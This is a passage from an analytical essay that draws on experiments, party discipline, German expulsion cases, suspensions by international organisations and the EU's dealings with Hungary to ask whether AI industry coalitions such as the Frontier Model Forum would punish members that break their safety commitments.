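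In *The social structure of cooperation and punishment*, Gintis and Fehr (2012) defended the wider theory by arguing that self-interest, repeated dealings and reputation cannot fully explain human cooperation. In *Strong reciprocity is real*, Guala (2012) granted that people have the motive but held to his main point. He noted that nobody had rigorously measured the costs and benefits of punishing in the field.

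Gächter's reply is convincing for groups whose members mostly comply, but it does not help with a coalition in which breaches are common and members let them pass. Guala's examples are the better guide there, and they suggest looking for sanctions that are easy to impose, private, or imposed by someone paid to do so.

### Judging one's own side

Players in these games are strangers with no shared reputation to protect, but social psychologists have also studied groups that have one. In 1988 José Marques and colleagues asked Belgian students to judge likeable and unlikeable Belgian and North African students. They judged unlikeable Belgians more harshly than unlikeable North Africans, and likeable Belgians more favourably than likeable North Africans. Marques and colleagues called this the black sheep effect, and found it only when the behaviour mattered to the group's identity. Psychologists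 usually explain it by saying that a bad member threatens the group's image and that condemning them helps protect it. If so, we would expect AI companies to be especially hard on a fellow signer whose conduct makes them all look careless.

Politicians are a good test because voters often blame a whole party for a scandal. In *Partisan Bias in Politicians' Perception of Scandals*, Schönhage and Geys (2020) asked 2,133 local councillors in the UK to imagine a major scandal involving several national politicians, either from the councillor's own party or from another one, chosen at random. Councillors expected the scandal to damage the party's national image more when the party was their own, by 0.3 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Their ratings of damage to the party's image in their own area showed no such difference.

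*Politicians and Scandals that Damage the Party Brand* (Schönhage and Geys, 2023), a companion paper, is apparently based on the same survey. It found that councillors were less likely to distance themselves from a scandal-hit party when it was their own, even though they expected a scandal there to do more damage. This reluctance was particularly strong among men.

This finding is weaker evidence against peer sanctions than it may appear. A councillor can demand that a disgraced MP resign and still stand by the party, so loyalty to the party need not mean leniency towards the offender. Similarly, an AI company could criticise another member of the Forum without disowning the Forum itself. The scandals were also imaginary, and only about one in nine councillors who received the survey completed it.

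Party leaders can punish an offender on behalf of all members by forcing him out. Wolsky (2020), in *Scandal, Hypocrisy, and Resignation*, tested whether this improves a party's standing with its own supporters. In one study, 507 Americans recruited online read about Tim Murphy, a Republican congressman who opposed abortion and had admitted to an affair. One group read only about the affair. A second also read that he had pressed his mistress to have an abortion, and a third read all of this and that Republican leaders had pushed him into resigning. Republicans who read about the resignation rated their party 8.9 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, than Republicans who read about the hypocrisy but not the resignation.

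The second study, with 504 participants, used the case of John Conyers, a Democratic congressman whom several women had accused of sexual harassment. His forced resignation made almost no difference to how Democrats rated their party. Wolsky suggests that the results may differ because Republicans value loyalty and authority more, or because the two stories differed. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because each party had its own scandal. Every participant also read about a scandal before rating the parties, so the Republican result does not show that a purge restores a party's original standing.

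The benefit of distancing oneself from an offender, d in the condition, therefore seems to exist in some cases but not in others. When it does exist, the whole party may share it, including members who did nothing to remove the offender. Rivals may also gain. Republicans who learned of Conyers's hypocrisy rated their own party at 68, compared with 59.3 among those who read only the accusations, though this result would fall just short of the usual level of significance under a stricter two-sided test.

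The black sheep effect and the councillors' loyalty can both be real. The Belgian students risked nothing by giving their ratings, whereas the councillors had to think about public acts, and their parties decide who may stand for election and who gets promoted. A person in that position can think very badly of a colleague and say nothing in public. The Detroit Chaldeans show a similar split between gossip and open reproach. This explanation is an inference, because the councillors rated the damage to the party and did not rate the offender. If it is right, AI companies will complain about each other in private far more than their public statements suggest.

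### From students and councillors to companies

Anger drives punishment in the laboratory, and it is the hardest part of the experiments to apply to companies. An angry executive who wants to suspend a fellow member has to persuade colleagues and perhaps a board, while lawyers consider how the other company might respond. Anger is more likely to drive acts that one person can carry out alone, such as giving an interview or posting on social media. The stakes were also smaller in the laboratory, where a vote to expel cost a Brown student about one cent and the Zurich students took home an average of 41 Swiss francs, then about $32.

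Players also had better information than companies do. They saw exactly what everyone had contributed, and nobody had a good excuse for contributing nothing. In another commentary on Guala's article, Eamonn Ferguson and Philip Corr note that people outside the laboratory often have legitimate reasons for not contributing, such as illness, and that others need to be able to recognize those reasons. An AI company can say that its new model was too similar to the last one to need new tests, and its competitors may be unable to show otherwise. Ferguson and Corr also cite evidence that people are less willing to punish offenders of high status, which fits the prediction that the largest members are treated more leniently.

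The councillors are more like companies in that their careers depend on a brand they share with the offender. But each answered alone about a hypothetical case. Their answers can show a reluctance to go against their own party, but not what a party's governing body would decide after taking legal advice.

The experiments are more useful for designing rules, since the same students behaved very differently depending on whether they could vote to expel each other. Some of the conditions that made voting work at Brown would be hard to reproduce in the Frontier Model Forum. An expelled player lost half of each round's income and had no better alternative, whereas an expelled company could keep selling its models. Players also knew each other only by letters on a screen, and they saw how many votes each person received but not who cast them. On a board as small as the Forum's, the accused company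 could probably guess who had voted against it.

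## When political parties discipline their own politicians

Unlike the Frontier Model Forum, political parties control their members' careers. In most parliamentary systems, a member of parliament needs the party's nomination to keep a seat and the leader's approval to become a minister. If even parties leave many breaches unpunished, a coalition with much less control over its members will probably do the same.

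### What a party can take away

Kam (2009), in *Party Discipline and Parliamentary Politics*, distinguishes cohesion from discipline, which look alike from outside. Cohesion is the extent to which a party's MPs act together, for instance by voting the same way. Discipline is cohesion that leaders achieve through sanctions or inducements. MPs who agree with each other vote together without discipline, just as AI companies may keep a promise because it suits them.

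Leaders have four main tools:

- Promotion. The leader chooses ministers and spokespeople, and can pass over a rebel.
- List places. In many proportional systems, voters choose a party and the party ranks its candidates. Those at the top take the seats, so moving an MP down the list can end a career.
- The whip. In Britain and similar systems this is an instruction on how to vote, and also membership of the party's group in parliament. An MP who loses the whip leaves the group but keeps the seat.
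- Expulsion, which ends membership of the party itself.

An MP who loses the party's support can stand as an independent or found a new party, but few who do so win. Leaving a party is usually much worse for an MP than leaving a trade association is for a company, which can keep its customers.

Parties also have people whose job is to punish rebels. Kam's chapter *The cost of dissent to the party* describes dissent as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by breaking ranks but all do worse if everyone does. A rebel wins attention and perhaps votes at home, while loyal colleagues have to defend an unpopular policy to their own constituents. Whips and leaders with jobs to hand out are a plausible solution, because punishment doesn't then depend on a member volunteering to impose it. Kam also points to evidence against this account, such as a study of British MPs titled *Legislator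 dissent does not affect electoral outcomes*, which suggests that rebels may not gain much.

### How much of party unity is discipline?

Kam counted how often at least one MP defied the party's instructions in four countries between about 1950 and 2004. This happened in 9 to 10% of votes for the two main British parties and 15% for Canada's Progressive Conservatives. In the lower house of the Australian parliament, Labor had a rebel in only 0.03% of votes. The measure exaggerates the difference somewhat, because a single rebel counts and the British parties have many more MPs. Still, MPs in all four countries vote with their party nearly all the time.

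It is hard to tell how much of politicians' party loyalty comes from fear of punishment. In *How Does Party Discipline Affect Legislative Behavior?*, Fiva and Nedregård (2024) studied Norway, where parties fully control who may stand for election. Some MPs lose a contest for renomination before their term ends, after which the party can no longer threaten to deny them a place on the ballot. Fiva and Nedregård compared changes in these MPs' behavior with changes among unopposed colleagues over the same period. The MPs who lost attended votes much less often, but did not clearly break with the party line more often. This suggests that they had voted with the party because they agreed with it.

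*Demotion and dissent in the Canadian Liberal Party, 1991–1997*, another chapter of Kam's book, describes a different response among Canada's Liberals. Sitting MPs to whom Jean Chrétien gave no government post after becoming prime minister in 1993 went on to cast more dissenting votes than their colleagues. Chrétien may have passed over the MPs he expected to be difficult. But MPs who have already been denied a post also have less to lose by dissenting, and the result fits Oliver's point that people resent punishment and contribute less afterwards.

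Threats can also fail against prominent members. In November 2002 the British Conservative leader, Iain Duncan Smith, ordered his MPs to oppose a bill allowing gay couples to adopt. When some refused, he allowed them to stay away from the vote. Several well-known Conservatives, including Kenneth Clarke and Michael Portillo, voted for the bill anyway. The attempt to impose discipline hurt Duncan Smith more than the rebels. Kam treats the episode as the turning point in his leadership, which ended a year later.

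Kam concludes that leaders combine promotion and threats with socialisation, a slower method by which MPs come to see loyalty as normal. This helps explain why parties can look disciplined while punishing few people. Socialisation takes years of working together, and an AI coalition formed in 2023 has had little time for it.

### The German roll-call study

The most direct test of whether parties punish rebels comes from Germany. In *Do Parties Punish MPs for Voting Against the Party Line?*, Kauder, Potrafke and Riem (2017) examined the parliament of 2009 to 2013, when MPs had to vote on unpopular rescue packages for Greece. They used 218 roll-call votes, which record how each MP voted, and counted a deviation whenever an MP voted differently from most of their party. Their sample was 257 MPs who had won seats through a party list in 2009 and stood on a list again in 2013. On average, these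 MPs deviated in 2% of the votes they took part in. Sixty-two never deviated, and the most rebellious did so in 18%.

Kauder and colleagues measured punishment in three ways. First, they counted how many places an MP dropped on the party's list between the two elections. Second, they repeated the count without candidates who appeared on only one of the lists, since newcomers can push an MP down even when no one means to punish them. Third, they checked whether an MP's new place was below the last one that had won a seat in 2009. If ten candidates had entered parliament from a list, for example, a fall from ninth to twelfth place would count, but a fall from second to fifth would not. About 9% of the MPs fell below this cutoff.

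None of the measures showed that parties punished dissent. With party, age, experience and activity in parliament held constant, an MP whose deviation rate was one standard deviation higher (about three percentage points) gained roughly 0.15 of a list place, which is indistinguishable from zero. The method could detect other influences, since being ten years older was associated with losing about 1.2 places. On the third measure, rebels seemed slightly less likely to fall below the line, but this result was no longer statistically significant when Kauder and colleagues left out the five most rebellious MPs.

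The sample contains only MPs who stood on a list again, so it omits those who received the harshest punishment, which was being refused a list place. Kauder and colleagues cite research by Andreas Wimmel, who found that many MPs from the liberal Free Democrats (FDP) got no list place after voting against the euro rescue packages. The Kauder study is therefore strong evidence that German parties rarely demoted ordinary dissenters, but much weaker evidence that they spared MPs who rebelled on the most contentious issue of the period. It also provides little evidence about the Christian Democrats, who contributed only 20 MPs to the sample because most of theirs had won seats directly in their districts.

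Research in other countries is just as mixed. According to studies that Kauder and colleagues cite, Italian parties gave safe places to loyal politicians, while Slovak MPs who broke ranks received better places than before.

### Why parties tolerate dissent

Kauder and colleagues suggest that dissent can help a party. A party whose MPs disagree in public may attract voters from both sides of an argument, and voters find it harder to blame the whole party when a policy fails. *How Open Lists Undermine the Electoral Support of Cohesive Parties* (Bräuninger, Däubler and colleagues, 2022) supports the first idea with an experiment conducted after the European migrant crisis. The researchers showed German voters real parties with fictitious candidates. The divided Christian Democrats won votes from the united Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party, under open lists, which let people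 vote for individual candidates.

Dissent can also help a party in negotiations. Kam notes that a party leader in a coalition government may let MPs rebel in order to tell the other parties that those MPs will never accept a proposal. Punishing rebels may also make them more popular. Wagner, Glinitzer and Vivyan (2020), in *Costly Signals*, argue that voters think better of a dissenting MP when dissent harms the MP's career, and report experiments in Britain, Germany and Austria that support this.

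Parties' tolerance of rebellion has limits, because visible division may lose them votes. In Kam's data, a rise of one percentage point in the share of parliamentary votes with a rebel went with a fall of 0.2 points in the party's vote share at the next election. This is only a correlation, and MPs may rebel more when their party is already unpopular.

Little of this applies to AI safety promises. A party can present disagreement to voters as a sign of its breadth, but a coalition gains nothing similar when one member skips tests that all of them promised to run. A company that broke its promise would be more like an MP caught in a scandal than one who voted against a bailout.

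### How one scandal hurts the whole party

In March 2021, several MPs from Germany's governing Christian Democrats (the CDU and its Bavarian sister party, the CSU) were publicly suspected of corruption in public procurement. Two states elected new state parliaments shortly afterwards. The suspected MPs did not sit in those parliaments, and one of the states had no implicated MP.

Leininger and Rudolph (2025), in *Can individual MPs damage their party's brand?*, estimated the damage by comparing people who had voted by post before the scandal broke with people who voted at polling stations after it. The two groups favour different parties even in ordinary years, so Leininger and Rudolph compared how each group's support had changed, a method called difference-in-differences. In an invented example, the party's support falls by two points among postal voters and six at polling stations. If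 the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the scandal reduced its support at polling stations by four points.

They too found a loss of four percentage points, a large reputational spillover that reached candidates who had nothing to do with the affair. In Kam's correlation, an equal loss goes with a 20-point rise in the share of votes in which at least one member rebels, which may be one reason parties worry more about scandals than about dissent. The British councillors had good reason to expect that a scandal would hurt their party's national image.

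The estimate assumes that, without the news, support for the party would have changed by the same amount among postal and polling-station voters. This is a strong assumption for an election during the pandemic, when many people who normally went to a polling station voted by post. But a change in voting habits alone seems unlikely to explain why the party did worse among people who voted after the news.

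Leininger and Rudolph note that parties are quick to blame a scandal on individuals. Voters evidently did not accept this. An AI company that blames one careless competitor may have the same trouble, though its customers can buy from it without supporting the competitor, whereas someone voting for a party cannot so easily avoid supporting its other politicians. In the condition for punishing, the study measures s, the harm one member does to another, but not p, the effect of a sanction, so it does not show whether swift punishment would have saved the party any votes.

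### What happens when a party tries to expel someone

Prominent expulsion cases have become more common in Germany, according to Verfassungsblog's *Parteiausschlussverfahren im Spannungsfeld von Identitätsfindung und Transformation* (2023), which mentions former chancellor Gerhard Schröder among the targets. German law makes expulsion difficult. A party may expel a member only if the member deliberately broke its statutes or seriously violated its principles or rules, and thereby did the party serious harm. A party tribunal decides, and the member can appeal to a higher one.

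Treiber (2024), in *Expelling controversies*, examined three recent attempts, which ended very differently.

| Member and party | What set off the dispute | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Max Otte, CDU | Stood as the AfD's candidate for federal president in February 2022 | Expelled; the decision was final by August 2022 |
| Boris Palmer, Greens | Remarks that many members considered racist; the state party sought expulsion in May 2021 | Settlement in April 2022 suspended his membership until the end of 2023; he left in May 2023 |
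| Sahra Wagenknecht, Left Party | Public attacks on the party's direction; members sought expulsion in 2021 | Party tribunals refused; she left in October 2023 with nine other MPs and founded a rival party |

Otte's case was the easiest, because nobody could dispute that he had stood for another party and few CDU members wanted to defend him. Even so, the procedure took about half a year, and a lawyer from an outside firm represented the party's federal executive. That firm's notice, Oppenländer's *Success for the CDU Federal Executive* (2022), reports that the party court in Cologne found this type of cooperation with the AfD contrary to CDU principles. The decision became binding when the deadline for an appeal passed. An appeal by Otte would have prolonged the case.

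Germany's Greens spent almost a year on disciplinary proceedings against Boris Palmer, the mayor of Tübingen, and ended up suspending his membership. In October 2022, while still suspended, he won another term as an independent. The party could take away its label, but Palmer had enough support of his own to win without it. In that respect, he was more like a large AI company than an ordinary MP.

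Treiber found that expulsion proceedings often fail to resolve conflicts, and that disputes involving larger groups tend to continue or get worse even after proceedings start. Wagenknecht had a faction behind her. The Left Party tried to expel her and failed, and when she later left, she took MPs with her and competed for the party's voters. This outcome seems worse for the party than the example in the theory section, in which a sanction has an even chance of driving the offender out.

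Three cases cannot show how often expulsion fails. Parties probably settle easier disputes with a warning or a quiet resignation, so the ones that reach a tribunal are likely to be the worst. Treiber concludes that parties need other ways to resolve conflicts, which fits Ostrom's finding that long-lived institutions begin with small penalties.

### When expelling a dissenter is wrong

Parties can also tolerate dissent on principle, not only out of weakness or calculation. In *Freedom of Speech Within Political Parties*, Bhatia and Wolkenstein (2021) argue that they often should. Members share responsibility for what their party does, in the sense that each can say "we did it". They can take that responsibility seriously only if they are free to criticise the party's decisions, even after they are made. The threat of expulsion discourages criticism even when leaders never carry it out. Bhatia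 and Wolkenstein therefore start from a presumption against punishing members for what they say.

Bhatia and Wolkenstein consider two objections, one of which is that membership is voluntary, so a dissenter can simply join another party. They reply that another party may be a poor substitute. In a two-party system, the only real alternative may stand for everything the member opposes, and new parties seldom win seats. Long-standing members may also lose friends and part of their identity by leaving. Bhatia and Wolkenstein concede that this reply is weaker for people who joined recently or have taken little part.

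The other objection is that parties exist to win elections and dissent makes them lose. The paper concedes more to this objection, accepting that a party may reasonably impose stricter limits during a campaign, when voters need a coherent message. But it argues that those limits should not continue after the campaign. Two of its examples, from Turkey and India, are senior politicians whose parties expelled them for criticising the leadership after an election.

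Expelling or suspending a politician can also backfire. In 1987 India's Congress Party expelled V. P. Singh, a rival of Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi, after he spoke about corruption in the government. Two years later Singh became prime minister, leading a new party. Britain's Labour Party suspended its former leader Jeremy Corbyn in October 2020 over his response to a report on antisemitism. During the suspension, some of his supporters resigned and he raised money for a legal challenge. The party readmitted him after three weeks but kept him out of its parliamentary group.

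The argument applies only to speech, so it would not be a reason to spare an MP who took bribes or a company that released a model without the promised tests. It would apply to a Forum member that publicly opposed the Forum's position on a new law. A company also loses much less by leaving, because it has no right to vote and no friendships to lose. But sanctions could discourage speech in a coalition too. If a coalition expelled any company that admitted to a safety failure, its members would have good reason to stop admitting failures, and AI companies rely on each other's candour to learn about new threats.

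### Which of these conditions AI coalitions meet

A party can punish a member most easily when nobody disputes what the member did. Otte's candidacy was public, whereas a tribunal has to interpret a remark or a political quarrel. AI coalitions meet this condition only in part, because a missing system card is easy to spot but careless testing is not. Visibility alone is not enough, since every German roll-call vote was on the public record and most rebels still kept their places.

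Elections give parties a deadline for dealing with an embarrassing member, and the Christian Democrats' loss shows how much can be at stake. AI companies have no such deadline. The nearest equivalent is a vote on legislation that would bind all of them, or a government decision about which developers to trust. A coalition might act quickly then to protect its reputation, but otherwise it can wait for attention to fade.

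The CDU lost little when Otte left, but the Left Party lost a great deal when Wagenknecht did. Few AI developers are as dispensable as Otte, and the Frontier Model Forum could not easily replace any of its six members. Losing one of the smaller companies that signed the White House commitments would matter less, but the other signers cannot remove it.

Clear rules would help a coalition punish members and would also protect the accused. German parties have legal grounds for expulsion, a tribunal and a right of appeal. This process led to a final decision against Otte and a refusal to expel Wagenknecht. Rules can set out the procedure in detail but leave the offence vague. Bhatia and Wolkenstein cite the constitution of Britain's Green Party, which allows expulsion when it "is in the Party's interest to do so". AI coalitions have published nothing as clear as the German rules. A company facing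 expulsion from the Forum could correctly object that it had broken no published rule and that its judges were its competitors.

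## When international organisations punish member states

International organisations have sometimes suspended a member without a written rule that allowed it. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, passed a special resolution to suspend South Africa although its rules gave it no power to suspend members. States resemble AI companies more than politicians do, because a large state can leave most organisations and function without them, and the members who judge it are its equals, while politicians answer to party leaders.

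### How often states suspend each other

The political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas have recorded every state that left an international organisation or was suspended or expelled from one. Their figures in Good Authority's *Exiting an international organization* cover 198 countries and 534 formal organisations, each with at least three member states, a founding treaty and an independent secretariat. Between 1939 and 2022 these organisations suspended members 101 times, or little more than once a year. That total includes permanent expulsions because they were so rare. States left voluntarily far more often, 387 times since 1914.

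Almost 70% of the suspensions followed political backsliding, a term that covers coups, serious election irregularities and large losses of democracy or human rights. Such suspensions became more common from the late 1990s, as organisations paid more attention to how their members governed. Suspensions peaked in 2013 and then declined until 2022.

Written rules explain little about when organisations suspend members. In *The Punishment Phase*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2014) found suspension provisions in the charters of 77 of 229 organisations (34%). Only 18 charters combined such a provision with a commitment to democracy, human rights or the rule of law, and only five of those 18 organisations had ever suspended a member for backsliding. Other organisations suspended members for backsliding without a relevant clause. They can fall back on the international law of treaties, which lets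 the remaining parties unanimously suspend a treaty in response to a serious breach. The Frontier Model Forum's lack of a published rule may therefore matter less than it seems. A written rule would not make its members want to suspend a company, and if they did want to, they could probably find a way without one.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas describe backsliding as common and suspension as rare, although the 101 suspensions do not give a rate of punishment. Their examples show how uneven the response can be. The African Union suspended Egypt in July 2013 after the army removed President Morsi, while many Arab leaders congratulated the new president. The Caribbean Community suspended Haiti in 2004 over the removal of its elected president, but the Organization of American States kept quiet. Guinea-Bissau had a long history of coups and attempted coups before the African Union suspended it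 in 2012.

*When States Misbehave* (Hardt and Sasley, 2018) counts ten suspensions by the African Union and its predecessor between 1991 and 2014, two by the Arab League, one by the Organization of American States, and none by the European Union or the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. These totals do not show what share of violations each organisation punished. The African Union may be stricter than the others, or its members may have had more coups.

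A coup is easy to punish because it happens on a particular day and everyone can see who carried it out. *Regional sanctions and the struggle for democracy* (Hellquist and Palestini, 2020) describes the coup as the model of a democratic crisis when regional organisations began to use sanctions more actively after the Cold War. When an elected government takes control of the courts and the press by passing laws over several years, the breach has no single date. In AI, a company that releases a model without its promised tests is more like the coup, while one that loosens its safety framework a little with every revision is more like the elected government.

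### Which offenders escape

Donno (2010) pointed out in *Who Is Punished* that organisations respond to some violations and ignore others, even in democratic regions. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that a state is significantly less likely to lose its membership if it is allied with a regional power, has a large economy or has a lot of oil. Their 2019 paper, *Credible Commitments?*, found strong support for the effect of oil in data from 1980 to 2010. It also found fewer suspensions where an organisation's size or voting rules gave more members the chance to block one.

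These results fit the prediction that coalitions treat their largest members leniently, since a powerful state can go elsewhere and the organisation may need its money. According to the 2014 paper, organisations are harsher towards severe violations and repeat offenders. In the same paper's data, allies of the United States got away with more human rights violations, but the pattern was not statistically significant.

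Computing power is probably the closest equivalent to oil among AI companies. A developer that trains its models in Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's data centres would hesitate to vote to suspend its supplier.

The Arab League fits the theory less well. In 2011 it suspended Libya and Syria for attacking peaceful protesters, although most of its members were autocracies and could soon face protests of their own. Some had already used violence against protesters, as von Borzyskowski and Vabulas recall in Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2026). Such governments ought to fear the precedent. Perhaps they expected to gain more by publicly distancing themselves from Libya and Syria, or doubted that anyone would apply the precedent to them. Members of a coalition can therefore be willing to punish another member even when they have behaved similarly themselves.

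### What suspension costs a state

A suspended state loses its vote and its place at meetings, but it seldom loses trade. The greater harm seems to be to its reputation. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025), in *Exit from International Organizations*, found that after a country leaves an organisation, firms that rate political risk are more likely to downgrade it, other countries are less likely to sign treaties with it, and it is less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council.

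These findings cover voluntary withdrawals as well as suspensions, so they do not isolate the effect of punishment. A coup would also alarm investors by itself, so it is hard to tell how much of a downgrade is due to the suspension that followed.

One organisation's decision may also encourage others to act. Russia lost its place in the Council of Europe and the UN's tourism organisation after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and African regional organisations suspended Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger after coups. But in each case the organisations were reacting to the same events and might have acted anyway. Others do not always follow, as their silence over Haiti shows. If a suspension from the Forum led governments or large customers to drop a company, that would hurt the company far more than losing its membership.

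Most suspensions are temporary. Almost 80% of suspended states return to the organisation, compared with half of those that withdrew. The Commonwealth suspended Nigeria in 1995, after its military government executed human rights activists, and readmitted it in 1999 when civilians returned to power. It suspended Pakistan after a coup in 1999, readmitted it in 2004 and suspended it again in 2007 over a state of emergency. Most organisations announce conditions for readmission, though they sometimes readmit the state before it has met them all. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas therefore treat suspension as a form of bargaining. They stress that suspension alone rarely brings about deep change.

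This high rate of return suggests that members' ability to leave is less of an obstacle to punishment than the theory implies. Fewer than 10% of states' threats to withdraw end in a withdrawal, according to a review by the political scientist Robert Keohane on the publisher's page for *Exit from International Organizations*. A coalition that gives in whenever a member threatens to quit therefore probably gives in too often.

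However, organisations mostly suspend states that need them and spare those that could manage outside, so the rate at which suspended states return is weak evidence of what a powerful member would do. Some weak states also leave after being suspended, as several did in the Sahel, the region south of the Sahara.

### How politicians protect their allies

In the European Union, members can also escape punishment because they have political allies in other countries. The EU's strongest sanction, under Article 7 of its treaty, is to suspend some of a member's rights, including its vote. The other governments must first agree unanimously that the member has seriously and persistently breached democratic values. The accused government can't vote on this, but any other government can block the finding, so two governments accused at the same time can protect each other.

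The European Parliament can take the milder step of passing a resolution that criticises the government. Its members (MEPs) sit in groups with politicians of similar views from other countries, so their votes show whether they put allies or principles first. Sedelmeier (2016), in *Protecting Democracy inside the European Union*, compared how seven groups responded to two governments. In Hungary, the right-wing party Fidesz won a two-thirds majority in 2010 and used it to change the constitution and entrench itself. In Romania, a centre-left government ignored constitutional court rulings in 2012 while trying to remove the centre-right president.

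| Group in the European Parliament | Hungary's right-wing government | Romania's left-wing government |
|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (centre right) | Opposed sanctions | Supported sanctions |
| Social Democrats | Supported | Supported |
| Liberals | Supported | Supported |
| Greens | Supported | Supported |
| United Left | Supported | Did not support |
| Conservatives and Reformists | Opposed | Did not support |
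| Europe of Freedom and Democracy (Eurosceptic) | Did not support | Did not support |

The European People's Party acted along party lines, defending its ally in Hungary and criticising its rival in Romania. But the Social Democrats criticised their own ally in Romania as well as their rival in Hungary. Sedelmeier explains the groups' positions by a combination of their distance from the accused government on the left–right scale, their commitment to liberal democracy, and their attitude to European integration.

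A group supported sanctions if it favoured integration and was either strongly committed to liberal democracy or a political rival of the accused. It opposed them if it lacked that strong commitment and was either close to the accused or hostile to integration. Eurosceptic groups refused to punish even their rivals, because they did not think the EU should judge a national government.

Sedelmeier had only 14 positions to explain, and some of the measurements are rough. Parliament never voted on Romania, so he relied on statements by group leaders and counted silence as opposition. He judged commitment to liberal democracy by a group's views on matters such as abortion and euthanasia, which may be why the United Left does not fit his explanation well. Romania was also an easy test of the Social Democrats' principles, because its government soon gave in to the EU's demands and they never had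 to vote for a penalty that would have hurt their ally.

Still, other research supports this explanation. In *Anchoring democracy from above*, Sedelmeier (2014) blamed partisan politics, together with weak agreement on the norms, for the EU's failure to use Article 7. In *Europe's other democratic deficit*, Kelemen (2017) compared the EU with democracies that have one region under authoritarian rule, and argued that national politicians tolerate such regions for partisan reasons.

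### Fidesz and the European People's Party

The EPP took almost nine years to suspend Fidesz. Most of the votes and dates below come from Sedelmeier's study and *Why does the European Right accommodate backsliding states* (Herman, Hoerner and Lacey, 2021).

| Date | What happened | What the EPP did |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Fidesz wins its two-thirds majority in Hungary | Keeps Fidesz as a member |
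| July 2011 | Parliament criticises Hungary's new constitution by 331 votes to 274 | Opposes the resolution |
| July 2013 | Parliament adopts a critical report by 370 votes to 249 | Splits, with many MEPs ignoring the group's position |
| December 2015 | Parliament deletes, by 325 votes to 322, a statement that the conditions for starting Article 7 have been met | Votes for the deletion |
| September 2018 | Parliament votes to start the Article 7 procedure | 115 of its MEPs in favour, 56 against, 28 abstaining |
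| March 2019 | The EPP suspends Fidesz's membership | |
| March 2021 | Fidesz leaves | |

Fidesz had 14 seats in the European Parliament of 2009 to 2014 and 12 in the next one. That was only about 5% of the EPP's total, which fell from 274 to 221. But the EPP was the largest group, and its size helped it win the most powerful posts in the EU. The group had already lost the British Conservatives in 2009. Fidesz's MEPs also voted loyally with the group on other matters.

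If all 12 of Fidesz's MEPs voted with their group in December 2015, they decided the result, because without them the deletion would have failed by 313 to 322. They would then have helped to acquit their own government. The governments that apply Article 7 exclude the accused government from their vote, but the Forum has not published any such rule for its board.

Poland's Law and Justice party (PiS), which took power in 2015, also attacked the independence of the courts, but it belonged to a smaller rival group. The EPP supported three of the four resolutions against Poland and had backed Article 7 proceedings by early 2018, about three years after PiS took office. The EPP took eight years to do the same with Hungary, and a majority of the group opposed six of the seven measures against that country. This is strong evidence that EPP membership protected Fidesz, particularly since Herman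 and colleagues consider Hungary's backsliding more aggressive than Poland's.

But the EPP was never united on the matter. Herman and colleagues measured its unity on 24 votes about democracy and the rule of law between 2011 and 2019. Their index is 100% if everyone in a group votes the same way and zero if the group splits evenly between yes, no and abstention. The EPP averaged 92.5% on all subjects, but 67.3% on these votes and 59% on the four about Hungary. The same formula gives about 37% for its vote in September 2018.

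EPP members also became more willing over the years to support such resolutions, whichever country they concerned. Herman and colleagues conclude that the wish to keep Fidesz was central, but that ideology and the interests of national governments also mattered. A government that will soon need Hungary's agreement on the budget or on refugees has a reason to tell its MEPs not to provoke Hungary.

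The EPP gave up very little when it finally sanctioned Fidesz. It suspended Fidesz from the party in 2019, but Fidesz's MEPs stayed in its parliamentary group, so the EPP could show its disapproval and keep their votes. Fidesz's seats had been worth about as much in 2015, when the EPP still protected it, so their value cannot explain the change. Protecting Fidesz must have become more damaging, as sharing a party with Viktor Orbán, the Hungarian prime minister, became more embarrassing elsewhere.

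### Why the EU began to withhold money

In 2021 the EU started to use material sanctions against Hungary and Poland, after relying mostly on criticism for more than a decade. Blauberger and Sedelmeier (2024), in *Sanctioning democratic backsliding in the European Union*, argue that the EU changed its approach because voters in other countries began to care about the backsliding and the offenders began to obstruct the EU's own work.

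Voters in other member states noticed what was happening in Hungary and Poland and increasingly disapproved. Mainstream parties could then win approval at home by supporting sanctions, and risked losing votes if they were seen as friends of an unpopular government. The pressure was greatest on parties that had been close to the offender, such as Germany's conservatives, who had sat with Fidesz in the EPP for years. In the condition for punishing, d had grown. Voters can evidently make parties want distance from an offender after a scandal abroad as well as after one at home.

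Public opinion seems to have supported this. AlphaGalileo's *Public support for rule enforcement to stop the decline of democracy* describes surveys in Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden in which a large majority wanted the EU to protect democracy in its member states.

Obstruction changed the minds of governments that cared less about democracy in Hungary. At first, both offenders took care to cooperate reliably, and the other governments left them alone to avoid risking that cooperation. According to *Why the EU has started to act against democratic backsliding* (Blauberger and Sedelmeier, 2024), the offenders gradually abandoned this restraint. They undermined the EU's response to the refugee crisis of 2015, challenged the supremacy of EU law and threatened to block the EU's long-term budget during the pandemic. Later, Hungary obstructed aid to Ukraine and sanctions against Russia. Governments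 have less to lose by antagonising a partner that is already disrupting joint decisions.

In December 2020, more than a year before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, governments adopted the regulation that links EU money to the rule of law, so the war cannot have started the change. The regulation also made punishment easier, because a qualified majority of governments can suspend payments under it and a single ally can no longer protect an offender.

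Blauberger and Sedelmeier put the total EU funding frozen since 2022 at €130 billion. In Poland, Donald Tusk's new government made getting the country's money released one of its first priorities. Orbán also wanted Hungary's money released, but tried to get it by threatening vetoes. In December 2023 the European Commission released €10.2 billion to Hungary days before a summit of EU leaders, which critics took as proof that the threats worked. Blauberger and Sedelmeier think other governments learned from the episode not to give in again, and point to the greater pressure those governments put on Hungary at the next summit.

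The explanation is plausible, but the evidence cannot rule out others. Public disapproval and obstruction grew over the same years in the same two countries, so it is hard to say which mattered more. Fidesz also left the EPP in 2021, the year the EPP's protection ended according to IGCC's *Five Questions on How Viktor Orbán Is Testing the EU’s Democratic Core*. Losing that protection may have made sanctions easier to adopt.

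Orbán eventually lost power, and his successor, Péter Magyar, took office on 9 May 2026. Hungary soon dropped a veto that had blocked EU sanctions on Israeli settlers, as Foreign Policy's *Hungary’s Power Shift Opens Door for EU Sanctions on Israel* (2026) reports. The frozen funds did not necessarily cause Orbán's defeat, since voters also had sixteen years of his government to judge.

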